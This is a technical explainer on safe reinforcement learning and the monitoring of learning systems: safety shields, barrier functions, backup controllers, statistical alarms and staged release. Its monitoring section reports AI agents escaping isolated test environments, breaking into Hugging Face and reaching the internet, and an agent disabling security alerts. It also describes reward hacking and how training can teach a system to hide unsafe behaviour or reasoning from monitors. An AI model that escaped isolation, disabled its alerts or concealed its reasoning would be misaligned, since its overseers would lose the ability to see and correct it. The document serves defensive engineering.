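From any situation in W, at least one action keeps the system in W, so the shield always leaves the controller an action it can take. The guarantee holds from the first action and for any learning algorithm.

The model can be rough, but it has to include everything the real environment can do. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could cause an overflow. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most shields require engineers to know the relevant dynamics, which they seldom do. Their shield works with a range of possible dynamics and keeps the probability of following the rule above a chosen level, even in the worst case within that range.

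### Barriers and braking distance

A control barrier function, h, is a number that is positive in safe situations, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. Aaron Ames and colleagues reviewed the method in 2019. Its basic condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that engineers choose. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore never leaves it. At each moment, the safeguard finds the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies the condition.

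Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf at speed v and can brake at a rate of b. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so at 1 metre per second with brakes of 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m. The barrier can be the distance left over:

h = distance to the shelf − v²/(2b)

If the robot accelerates at u, then h changes at a rate of −v − v × u/b, and the condition becomes

u ≤ b × (α × h/v − 1)

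If α is 20 per second and the robot is moving at 1 m/s, then h is 0.05 when it is 0.3 m from the shelf, so its acceleration u can be at most 0. The robot may hold its speed but not increase it. If it were still moving at 1 m/s at 0.275 m, it would have to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.25 m it would have to brake as hard as it can.

Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop. At 0.3 m from the shelf, the true value of h is −0.2 and a collision is already unavoidable, but a safeguard that still uses the old braking figure calculates h as 0.05 and lets the robot keep its speed. Even with full braking from there, the robot would hit the shelf at about 0.63 m/s. A safeguard with the right figure would have started slowing the robot at 0.55 m.

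A barrier based only on distance would fail even on a dry floor, because a robot can be far enough from an obstacle to satisfy the barrier but moving too fast to stop. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) therefore predicts a full stop before each command. For a four-legged robot, the safeguard checks 120 laser-scanner directions at 20 future moments, or 2,400 possible collisions, and combines them into a single condition. The whole process takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 when a standard solver handles each condition separately.

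### Handing control to a simpler controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module can switch to a simpler baseline controller. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, so they don't have to verify the advanced one, which might be a neural network. In its simplest form, the switching condition is:

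leave the policy in control only if, from every situation it could reach before the next check, the backup can still keep the robot safe

Suppose the module checks the warehouse robot every 0.1 seconds, and the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s². By the next check, a robot moving at 1 m/s could travel 0.105 m and reach 1.1 m/s. On a dry floor it would then need about 0.3 m to stop, so the backup has to take over when about 0.41 m remains.

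In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to the neural controller and retrained it while the system ran. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, checked the backup's plans at runtime so that it didn't have to be verified in advance. They proved that this prevents collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes give unsafe commands.

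Backup controllers can greatly reduce the harm done during learning. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated robot strays too far from a normal standing position. Compared with standard training, this cut the number of falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots, and final rewards were at least as high. Reward-based updates to the policy being trained use only the steps it controlled, because treating the recovery controller's actions as the policy's own would distort the updates. The policy also learns to imitate the recovery controller, but only from successful recoveries.

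However, on one of the three robots, 8.7% of recoveries still ended in a fall. A controller with that failure rate is useful for protecting a simulated robot, but it isn't the verified backup that Simplex requires.

### Tests on physical robots

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier safeguard to existing policies for a robot arm and a walking humanoid. Cinun and Hu ran their four-legged robot through each of two obstacle courses 30 times.

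| Robot | Without a safeguard | With a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| H1 humanoid, walking | 10.04 violations per second | 0.80 violations per second |
| Kinova arm, starting from an unfamiliar position | Exceeded a joint limit and shut down | No violations |
| Go2 four-legged robot, two courses | 10% and 0% of runs succeeded | 73.3% and 76.7% of runs succeeded |

The humanoid's violations were breaches of its own limits, mostly on motor torque, and don't measure danger to people. The safeguard eliminated the torque violations but reduced joint-speed violations only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second. A second version raised joint-speed violations to 1.32 per second.

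The arm lost no measurable accuracy in ordinary use. For the humanoid, Muraccioli and colleagues report how much the safeguard changed the commands rather than how often it intervened. The better version changed the combined torque across all joints by 2.6 newton-metres on average and by up to 39.4. The large corrections came mainly when the feet hit the ground.

The Go2 results don't separate the effect of the safeguard from the effect of training with it, because the policy that ran without a safeguard had also trained without one. With an ordinary barrier that did not predict a full stop, the robot succeeded in 56.7% of runs on the first course and 16.7% on the second. The gap on the second course, 23 successes against 5, is far too large to be due to chance.

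In all these tests, the policies stayed frozen while the physical robots ran, so the results show that safeguards can restrain a trained policy but provide little evidence about exploration on real machines. Wendl and colleagues did test exploration, using a remote-controlled race car that learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its cautious starting policy, and its total penalty for unsafe behaviour stayed within the set limit throughout. This is encouraging, though a small car on a test track is much easier to protect than a robot working among people.

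### Exploring in a working building

Some of the best evidence from ordinary use comes from cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind and Google system that controlled the cooling of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. The system chose new settings every five minutes, sometimes trying ones with uncertain effects to learn from them, and retrained every day on the latest data.

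The system had to follow 59 rules about its actions and 24 about the sensor readings that resulted. It could check the first kind directly. For the second kind, it trained several neural networks to predict the readings and allowed an action only if

average prediction + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

Here α sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7°C. If the networks predict 6.8°C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and α is 1, the total is 7.1°C, so the system discards the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if no safe action remained, the building's existing controller took over again, much as in Simplex.

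Each trial lasted three months, with the learning system and the existing controller alternating daily. The learning system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing controller did, partly because some limits were too tight for either to meet. The learning system therefore explored without becoming noticeably less reliable, although the safeguard did not prevent every violation.

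*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 trial in a working data centre where reinforcement learning from recorded data achieved similar savings, of 14–21%. Exploration is relatively safe in cooling because buildings warm up slowly and a person can step in long before anybody comes to harm.

### Wrong models and faulty sensors

All three runtime safeguards can fail in the way the braking example did. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the official model of their humanoid was wrong by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. They corrected most of the error and added software that estimates unexpected forces. Their analysis shows that if unmodelled forces can accelerate a joint by up to δ more than predicted, the joint can exceed its speed limit by up to δ/α. With δ at 2 radians/s² and α at 20 per second, the excess can reach 0.1 radians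 per second. The humanoid had no violations in simulation, where the model was nearly exact.

Cinun and Hu also prove that their safeguard keeps the robot safe, but only for an idealised robot that the safeguard corrects continuously. In their hardest simulated course, which had tighter gaps and unfamiliar obstacles, 38.6% of runs ended in a collision or a fall.

Engineers can choose cautious braking figures, such as by always assuming a wet floor. At 0.3 m from a shelf, this limits the robot to 0.77 m/s instead of 1.1 m/s, so it works more slowly even when the floor is dry. Engineers can also have the safeguard learned from data, but *Shield-Loco* (2026) warns that learned safeguards for legged robots remain vulnerable in situations unlike their training. If the robot learns its braking figure, a monitor also has to check that the figure is still correct.

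Safe exploration depends on sensors as much as on models. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, plans a path through it and then reacts too late to stop. At 1 m/s, each 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.1 m to the stopping distance. In the cooling trials, temperature readings drifted and then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. A backup controller offers little protection if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes how using different kinds of sensors or algorithms makes such shared failures less likely.

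### When stopping is dangerous

A wheeled robot can usually stop and wait. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations in training a simulated car, for which stopping was known to be safe. But a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over, and a robot that stops while holding a heavy box above somebody may be more dangerous than one that finishes the movement.

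Safeguards can also turn one kind of failure into another. Muraccioli and colleagues commanded their simulated humanoid to walk very fast in 200 trials. Without the safeguard, 84% of trials ended with a joint exceeding its limits and 16% with the robot's own parts colliding. With the safeguard, every trial ended in a fall. The robot stayed up slightly longer (a median of about 3 seconds instead of 2.6) and avoided damaging its joints, but the fall might be worse for a person standing beside it.

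Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, so the barrier condition can't be used to choose one. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a safeguard for these cases that chooses the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. When a strong push meant their humanoid could not both stay upright and keep clear of a person, the safeguard made it fall away from the person. In simulated walking, the safeguard achieved a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward. It has no formal guarantee because it relies on a learned estimate of harm. The tests on a physical robot were demonstrations without measured rates.

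### Harms that nobody wrote down

A safeguard protects people only from harms that engineers have expressed as a rule or a number. A rule that keeps the warehouse robot half a metre from every person won't stop it from leaving a crate in front of a fire exit. Distance is easy to measure, but nobody has a comparable barrier function for flattery or bad advice, so these methods are much less useful for systems that learn from conversations.

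The rules took a long time to write, even for a well-understood building. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every constraint in advance. Some of the rules they did write conflicted, leaving the system with no permitted action.

### Learning to rely on the safeguard

A policy that trains behind a safeguard may never learn to be safe without it. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy commands 2 m/s near a worker, the safeguard reduces this to 0.3 m/s, and the box arrives safely. If the learning process credits the reward to the original command, the policy learns that 2 m/s works well. Alshiekh and colleagues allow this, provided the safeguard, which they call a shield, stays on permanently. They also describe penalising the unsafe command, but the shield must still stay on because the penalty doesn't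 guarantee that the final policy will avoid that command.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that adding a safeguard only after training often makes a controller perform worse, because the policy hasn't learned to allow for the safeguard's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same safeguard in training and in use, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. In *CBF-RL* (2025), by contrast, a humanoid was trained with a barrier so that it would learn the limits itself, and it then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no safeguard running.

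Engineers can test how much a policy depends on its safeguard by switching the safeguard off in a simulator. Cinun and Hu did this on courses like those used in training. A policy trained with an ordinary barrier succeeded in 90.1% of runs with its safeguard on and 76.6% with it off. A policy trained with their own safeguard succeeded in 99.7% and 95.1%, which suggests that it had learned to avoid most collisions itself. Its failure rate still rose about sixteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.9%, so even this policy would become much more dangerous if the safeguard failed.

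Rewarding a policy for needing fewer corrections does not reliably solve this. When Cinun and Hu removed such a reward, the success rate with the safeguard on fell from 98.8% to 95.6% on the easiest unfamiliar course but rose from 61.4% to 76.2% on the hardest.

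## How does a monitor notice that a learning system has gone wrong?

Engineers rely on monitors to find problems that get past runtime safeguards. But a monitor needs time to gather evidence, and a learning system may change before the monitor has enough.

### What engineers can watch

The table lists six signals, roughly in the order in which they can give a warning.

| Signal | Example from the warehouse | When a warning can come | What it misses |
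|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Tonight's update changes the policy far more than usual | Before the new version starts work | Small changes with large effects |
| Inputs | More glossy boxes than last month | Before the robot acts | A policy that has got worse at familiar boxes |
| Internal activations | Network activity like that before past failures | While the robot is choosing an action | Failures unlike the known ones |
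| Actions | Faster turns near people | During the action, often before any harm | Harm from actions that look normal |
| Interventions | Workers press the stop button more often | Just before or after the harm | Problems that nobody sees |
| Outcomes | More dropped boxes | After the harm, sometimes by months | Rare harms and harms that nobody records |

The early signals tend to be weaker evidence than an actual failure, such as a dropped box, because a change like a new mix of boxes may cause no trouble.

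The number of interventions depends on the operators as well as the robot. Suppose operators step in on 80% of bad lifts in the first month, then come to trust the robot and step in on only 40%. Interventions halve even though the robot has not improved. Engineers can also count how often the runtime safeguard changes a command, because that count doesn't depend on anybody's attention.

Engineers monitor a network's internal activations with probes, which are small classifiers that read those activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, fast enough for real-time use, that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking in language models. But an update can change what a pattern of activity means, so engineers need to retest a probe whenever the network changes.

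A monitor that checks actions one at a time can miss a problem that develops over many of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

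### When the right answer comes late

Outcomes are the best evidence, but they can arrive late or not at all. The robot's sensors register a dropped box at once, but a cracked jar inside an intact box is found only when the customer opens the box, perhaps a week later. At 100,000 picks a month, the robot makes about 23,000 more picks in that week. If it updates every five hours, the policy that cracked the jar is more than 30 versions old by the time the customer complains.

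Missing reports can mislead even more than late ones. If one in five customers with a cracked jar complains, 100 complaints mean 500 cracked jars. If the company then makes complaining easier and two in five complain, complaints double even though the robot cracks no more jars than before.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, explains that engineers often lack the correct answers while a system is running, so they estimate its performance from changes in its inputs and predictions. Suppose the robot drops 6% of glossy boxes and 1.5% of others. If the share of glossy boxes rises from 10% to 30%, engineers can calculate that the expected drop rate rises from about 2% to 2.9% without counting any drops. But the calculation assumes that the drop rate for each type of box stays the same, and an update can change those rates, so estimates like this suit frozen systems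 much better than learning ones.

Another option is to check a random sample. A worker who opens 100 randomly chosen boxes a day gets a fair estimate of the damage, regardless of how many customers complain. But 100 results a day may be too few to detect a change quickly.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

How many results does it take to detect that the drop rate has doubled? A common test for this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a score of the evidence that the drop rate has risen from 2% to 4%. After each pick, the score changes by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 4% than at 2%:

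drop: ln(0.04 / 0.02) = +0.693

success: ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + change)

The score never falls below 0. Without this floor, a year of good performance would leave a large negative score, which a sudden decline would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

Suppose the score is 0 and the robot drops a box. The score rises to 0.693, and 34 successes in a row bring it back to 0. At a 2% drop rate, the robot drops a box about once every 50 picks, so the score usually returns to 0 between drops. At 4%, there are only about 24 successes between drops, which subtract 0.495 from the score, so it climbs by about 0.2 per drop. It reaches an alarm threshold of 9.2 after about 46 drops, or roughly 1,160 picks.

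The threshold also controls false alarms. With a threshold of h, a healthy robot makes at least eʰ picks between false alarms on average, so a threshold of 9.2 guarantees an average of at least about 10,000 picks. At these drop rates, the true average is far higher, about two million picks. Lowering the threshold to 4 would cut the detection delay to about 420 picks and still keep false alarms about 12,000 picks apart on average, so the threshold is worth tuning in a simulation.

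The delay also depends on the size of the change. With the threshold at 9.2, a jump to 10% sets off the alarm after about 180 picks, but a rise to 3% takes about 4,500. The worker who opens 100 boxes a day would need nearly 12 days to detect damage doubling from 2% to 4%. For harms as rare as one-in-a-million collisions, the wait is again about 20 robot-years.

### When the policy changes before the alarm

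At 100,000 picks a month, 1,160 picks take a little over eight hours. A robot that updates every five hours will have changed its policy at least once by then. If it updates every 300 picks, it will go through nearly four versions before the alarm sounds, and no single version will have made enough picks for the test to evaluate it.

If engineers reset the score at every update, it would describe only the current version, but very few bad versions would set off the alarm before the next one replaced them. A version that drops 4% of boxes raises the score by only about 2.4 in 300 picks.

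Carrying the score over from one version to the next works better. An alarm then means that recent versions, taken together, have dropped too many boxes. That is a good reason to act, for example by rolling back, although the alarm doesn't identify the version at fault. Counting drops separately for each version can narrow the search.

A monitor can collect data faster from a fleet than from one robot, because a hundred robots sharing one policy make 1,160 picks in about five minutes. But a fleet that also shares its learning may update so quickly that the policy still changes before the monitor has enough picks to judge it.

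### Tests that engineers can check at any time

An ordinary statistical test designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if engineers fix the sample size in advance and test once. If engineers watching a live dashboard test after every batch of data and stop at the first alarming result, the chance rises to about 19% over ten tests and keeps rising with more.

An anytime-valid test keeps its promise however often engineers check it. To see how, imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the robot drops no more than 2% of boxes. The gambler starts with $1. Each drop multiplies the money by 0.04/0.02 and each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. If the drop rate really is 2%, the average multiplier is

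0.02 × (0.04/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

so the bet is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that a gambler making only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the alarm sounds at $20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if engineers look after every pick for years.

The logarithm of the gambler's money changes by the same amounts as the CUSUM score but, unlike the score, has no lower limit. If the robot is bad from the start, the test needs about 380 picks to detect it. After 1,000 good picks, the gambler typically has a fraction of a cent left, and detecting the same decline takes nearly 1,200 picks. Restarting the test regularly avoids this delay, but each restart brings its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

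### Checking a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of betting to check whether a robot's safety certificate still holds. The certificate is a number, B, that depends on the robot's situation. B must be at least 1 outside the safe region, and inside that region it must not rise on average as the robot moves. (For the control barrier function h, by contrast, high values mean safety.) If B meets both conditions and starts at 0.05, the robot has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

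When a neural network learns B from data, the certificate may be wrong from the beginning, or become wrong when conditions change. The monitor therefore bets that B is rising:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × change in B)

λ is the size of the bet. The monitor bets more when B has recently tended to rise, and nothing when it has tended to fall. If λ is 4 and B goes from 0.20 to 0.25, the evidence grows by 20%.

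Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated systems, using 1,000 starting points for each system and a 5% limit on false alarms. For one system with a valid certificate, the alarm sounded in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting point. They then broke another system's certificate by adding a disturbance partway through each run. For 82% of the starting points, the alarm sounded in more than 5% of runs. With a simpler monitor, which sounded the alarm when B itself had grown enough, this happened for only 18% of the starting points.

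The method keeps the policy and the certificate fixed within each episode, such as one attempt at a task, and resets the accumulated evidence before the next. This would suit Pan and Feng's robot fleet, whose robots switch policies only between attempts, but not Lyft's matching system, which learns continuously and has no natural breaks to divide its operation into episodes.

An update in the middle of a task makes an alarm harder to interpret. The limit on false alarms could still hold if B never rose on average under either policy. But the network learned B from the old policy's behaviour, and the new policy might take a different, equally safe route along which B rises. The alarm would then correctly show that the certificate no longer holds, even though the new route is safe. If the new policy is dangerous, the monitor has only the rest of the task to gather evidence against it.

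False alarms can add up even if the system updates only between tasks. If a robot makes 1,000 attempts a day, with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm in each, it could have up to 50 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, engineers could divide the limit by 1,000. The evidence would then have to reach 20,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm.

### How early can a failure detector warn?

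Cao and colleagues also tested their monitor on π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action policy. A robot arm had three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, such as turning the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. They ran each fault from ten starting positions per task, which gave 180 faulty runs. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

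The table compares three ways to set the alarm. The limit on false alarms applies to each run and follows from the method's proof.

| Alarm setting | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs that left the safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 46.1% |
| Threshold low at first, then rising | 27% | 10.6% |
| Constant threshold | 10% | 22.2% |
| Threshold high at first, then falling | 10% | 36.1% |

The most sensitive setting kept 64 of 83 dangerous runs (77%) inside the safe area. No run without a fault set off the alarm, but if there were only 30 such runs, one from each starting position, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

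In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm sounded at step 154. Without the monitor, the arm left the safe area at step 206, so the warning came 52 steps early. In some other runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to sound the alarm. To prevent those failures, engineers would need a safeguard that checks each command before the arm carries it out.

The alarm sounded in 76% of the faulty runs, including at least 54 that would have stayed inside the safe area. Stopping the runs prevented few successes, because the faults had already ruined most attempts. The arm completed its task in 5.6% of faulty runs with the monitor and 6.7% without it. Stopping so often would prevent many more successes on a robot that usually succeeds despite small faults.

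The team then used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands. In new runs with the same faults and starting positions, the arm completed 56% of its tasks and left the safe area in 0.6% of runs. The alarm still sounded in 18% of runs.

Cao and colleagues cite another detector for such policies, which uses CUSUM with a threshold based on successful runs. After an update, engineers might have to collect new successful runs because the old ones came from a different policy. The certificate method avoids this step, but the certificate may need retraining.

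### Choosing what to compare with

Every detector needs a baseline for normal behavior. For a learning robot, a recent baseline can hide a slow decline, while the original baseline can make an improvement look like a fault.

Engineers can use both references and add a fixed set of test tasks, such as 500 standard boxes that the robot handles once a week. Because the boxes stay the same, a change in the results can't come from a different mix of work. The table shows how to read the three comparisons of drop rates together.

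| Compared with last week | Compared with the acceptance test | On the standard boxes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | Worse | Worse | A slow decline |
| Worse | Worse | Suddenly worse | A bad update or a sudden fault |
| Worse | Worse | About the same | Harder boxes or a change in the building |
| About the same | Worse | Better | The robot has improved and taken on harder work |

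If there is a digital twin, engineers can also check how closely it matches the real system. They can also run the original checkpoint on the standard boxes using the same arm. If the checkpoint does worse than it used to, worn pads are a more likely cause than the new policy.

If the alarm sounds at 16 drops in 500 picks, it will detect a rise in the drop rate from 2% to 4% about 85% of the time, and it will sound falsely about once every 20 weeks.

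OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar mixture for language models. OpenAI keeps fixed tests for known failures and tracks the results from one model to the next. It also has different models continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point. When a model calls a tool, another model simulates the response based on recorded ones. This makes versions easier to compare than in live use, where users and tasks keep changing.

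However, a model may detect that a test is artificial. An OpenAI study found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A fixed test can therefore help engineers compare two versions even when it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

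### Watching a model while it trains

A large training run poses the same problem more acutely, because the model changes at every step. OpenAI tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across the steps of its reinforcement learning runs and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on monitoring and isolation during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave.

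OpenAI expanded this monitoring after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report from Diario TI, the incident began during internal security tests in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by human responders. Activation probes do the initial screening, which takes the least compute. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigative agent examines suspicious cases in more depth. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with other records, such as network logs, to determine whether to alert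 a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI uses the reviewer model to check its most advanced training runs directly, without first screening them with probes. The reviewer checks these runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For other work, the company also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, which could reveal problems they missed.

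OpenAI replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring system running. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI had designed the system with this incident in mind, so an unfamiliar failure might take longer to detect.

In September, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours, more than two of them after the review had started. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation.

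Engineers also need to keep the system from interfering with its own monitor. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent applied that instruction to security alerts too and disabled them. It should not have been able to turn those alerts off.

Training can weaken a monitor even if the system has no access to it. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 80 dangerously fast turns a week in view of a camera and 20 behind a shelf, and engineers subtract reward for each turn the monitor flags. The robot may learn to slow down only in view of the camera. The alarms would stop, but the 20 dangerous turns behind the shelf would continue. Similarly, penalising a language model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to leave that reasoning out of what it writes. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat, and tests for this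 during training. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by leaving at least one monitor's alarms out of the reward.

### More alarms than people can check

An alarm helps only if somebody has time to deal with it. Suppose a hundred warehouse robots make 333,000 picks a day and one pick in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous picks and wrongly flags one safe pick in 1,000 produces about 3 real alarms and 333 false ones each day. Checking them all takes more than 11 hours at two minutes each. A worker who finds that 99 alarms in 100 are false will probably start to skim them.

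A second stage can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. If it passes on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the worker gets about 19 alarms a day and can check them in under 40 minutes. But the two stages together catch only 81% of the dangerous picks. A third stage that also passes on 90% of the real alarms would reduce this to 73%. Engineers therefore need to measure how many known failures reach a person, because each stage can perform well while the whole system misses many of them.

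They also need to decide which alarms can wait for a person. A two-minute wait is fine for a dropped box, but a robot arm that leaves its safe area within 40 steps needs an automatic stop, with a person investigating afterwards.

### Monitors that learn

If a system keeps changing, its monitor may need to learn too. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a learning monitor in *SafeCoEvo*, using agents built on language models. The model that did the tasks stayed frozen, while the safety system around it updated its written rules, permissions and notes after each task. The safety system also included a guard, a smaller model that judged whether each risky step was safe. Halfway through a series of 1,024 tasks, the researchers retrained the guard on its earlier judgements, penalising missed dangers more heavily than false alarms.

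| Safety system | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| SafeCoEvo, with everything frozen | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Best rival, which also learned | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, updating rules and notes only | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, also retraining the guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement over the frozen version came from the written rules and notes, which people can read and correct. Retraining the guard helped less. On 300 separate test tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.7% after one round of retraining and 5.7% after a second, a difference of about six tasks that could be due to chance.

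The retrained guard also raised slightly more false alarms. On one outside set of examples, it recognised 75.5% of the unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, but wrongly flagged 11.7% of the safe ones, up from 10.4%. Where safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones, as in the warehouse, retraining could add far more false alarms than correct ones.

After each task in the experiment, the benchmark provided an official judgement of whether the outcome was safe, which a monitor in ordinary use may not get. If the guard misses a danger and nobody records it, training would treat the mistake as a correct decision. Users who want fewer interruptions could also teach the guard to approve too much by complaining whenever it blocks them.

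The results were easier to interpret because the task model was frozen and only the safety system could change. If the system and its monitor both learn, a fall in alarms could mean that the system has become safer or that the monitor has become less strict. To tell which, engineers can run a frozen copy of the old monitor on the same activity. Suppose alarms fall from 50 a day to 30, but the frozen copy still raises 48. Most of the fall then comes from the change in the monitor, and engineers can check the alarms that only the frozen copy raised to see whether the new version is missing real dangers.

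## How should each update be tested, released and reversed?

A monitor can detect a bad update only after robots start using it. A release process is meant to stop bad updates earlier, or at least keep them from reaching more than a few robots. Suppose a hundred warehouse robots share one policy, and last night's training produced a checkpoint that turns faster while carrying glossy boxes. The table shows that checkpoint's path from the training computer to the whole fleet.

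| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Known skills and safety behaviours that have got worse | Problems for which nobody wrote a test |
| Trial in the digital twin | Drops and collisions in simulated work | Anything the twin gets wrong |
| Running unseen beside the current policy | Unusual or late commands | What those commands would have caused |
| Release to a few robots | Real drops and emergency stops | Rare harms, and problems that arise only among many robots |
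| Wider release | Rarer harms, and robots blocking each other | Harms that take months to appear |

### Before any robot uses the update

Regression tests repeat tasks that earlier versions passed, such as lifting the 500 standard boxes or slowing down in recorded scenes with a person nearby. Engineers usually add a test after each accident, so the tests mostly cover past failures. If no test includes long boxes, a policy that swings them into the next aisle can still pass.

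The new policy can make thousands of fast turns near simulated people in the twin, which nobody would allow near real people. But the old policy always turned slowly, so the twin has little data on fast turns, the behaviour the update introduces.

Next, the new policy runs in shadow mode. It receives live camera images and computes commands, but the robot carries out only the current policy's commands. Engineers can count how often the two policies disagree and how often the runtime safeguard would have blocked the new policy's commands. They can't see whether a faster turn would have made the box slip, because the robot never makes that turn.

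### Estimating results from the old policy's data

Off-policy evaluation uses records of the old policy's work to estimate how well a new policy would do. The basic method gives each recorded action a weight:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose the old policy lifted 900 glossy boxes by suction and dropped 36, and lifted 100 by pinching and dropped 1. The new policy would use suction 10% of the time and pinch 90% of the time. Each suction lift then counts 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 times, and each pinch counts 9 times. The estimated drop rate is

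(36 × 0.11 + 1 × 9) / 1,000 = 1.3%

The update looks like a large improvement on the old policy's rate of 3.7%, but the estimate would have been 2.2% if one more pinched box had slipped. Dividing the number of records by their average squared weight gives roughly the number of lifts by the new policy that would be equally informative. Here the average is 8.1, so the 1,000 records are equivalent to about 123 such lifts.

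Off-policy evaluation is much less reliable for long tasks, because the weights of successive actions multiply. If an update raises the chance of pinching from 50% to 56%, 1,000 recorded lifts are still as informative as about 986 lifts under the new policy. But if a task contains 240 such choices, 1,000 recorded attempts are only as informative as about 32 under the new policy. And if the old policy never tried an action, its records contain no information about that action's results. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for small changes to short tasks.

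### From two robots to a hundred

If the update passes these checks, engineers can run it on two randomly chosen robots for a day while the other 98 keep the current policy. The two robots make about 6,700 picks that day. If the new policy doubles the drop rate from 2% to 4%, they drop about 130 extra boxes, compared with about 6,700 extra if the whole fleet had switched. The alarm test for a doubled drop rate would typically trigger in about four hours.

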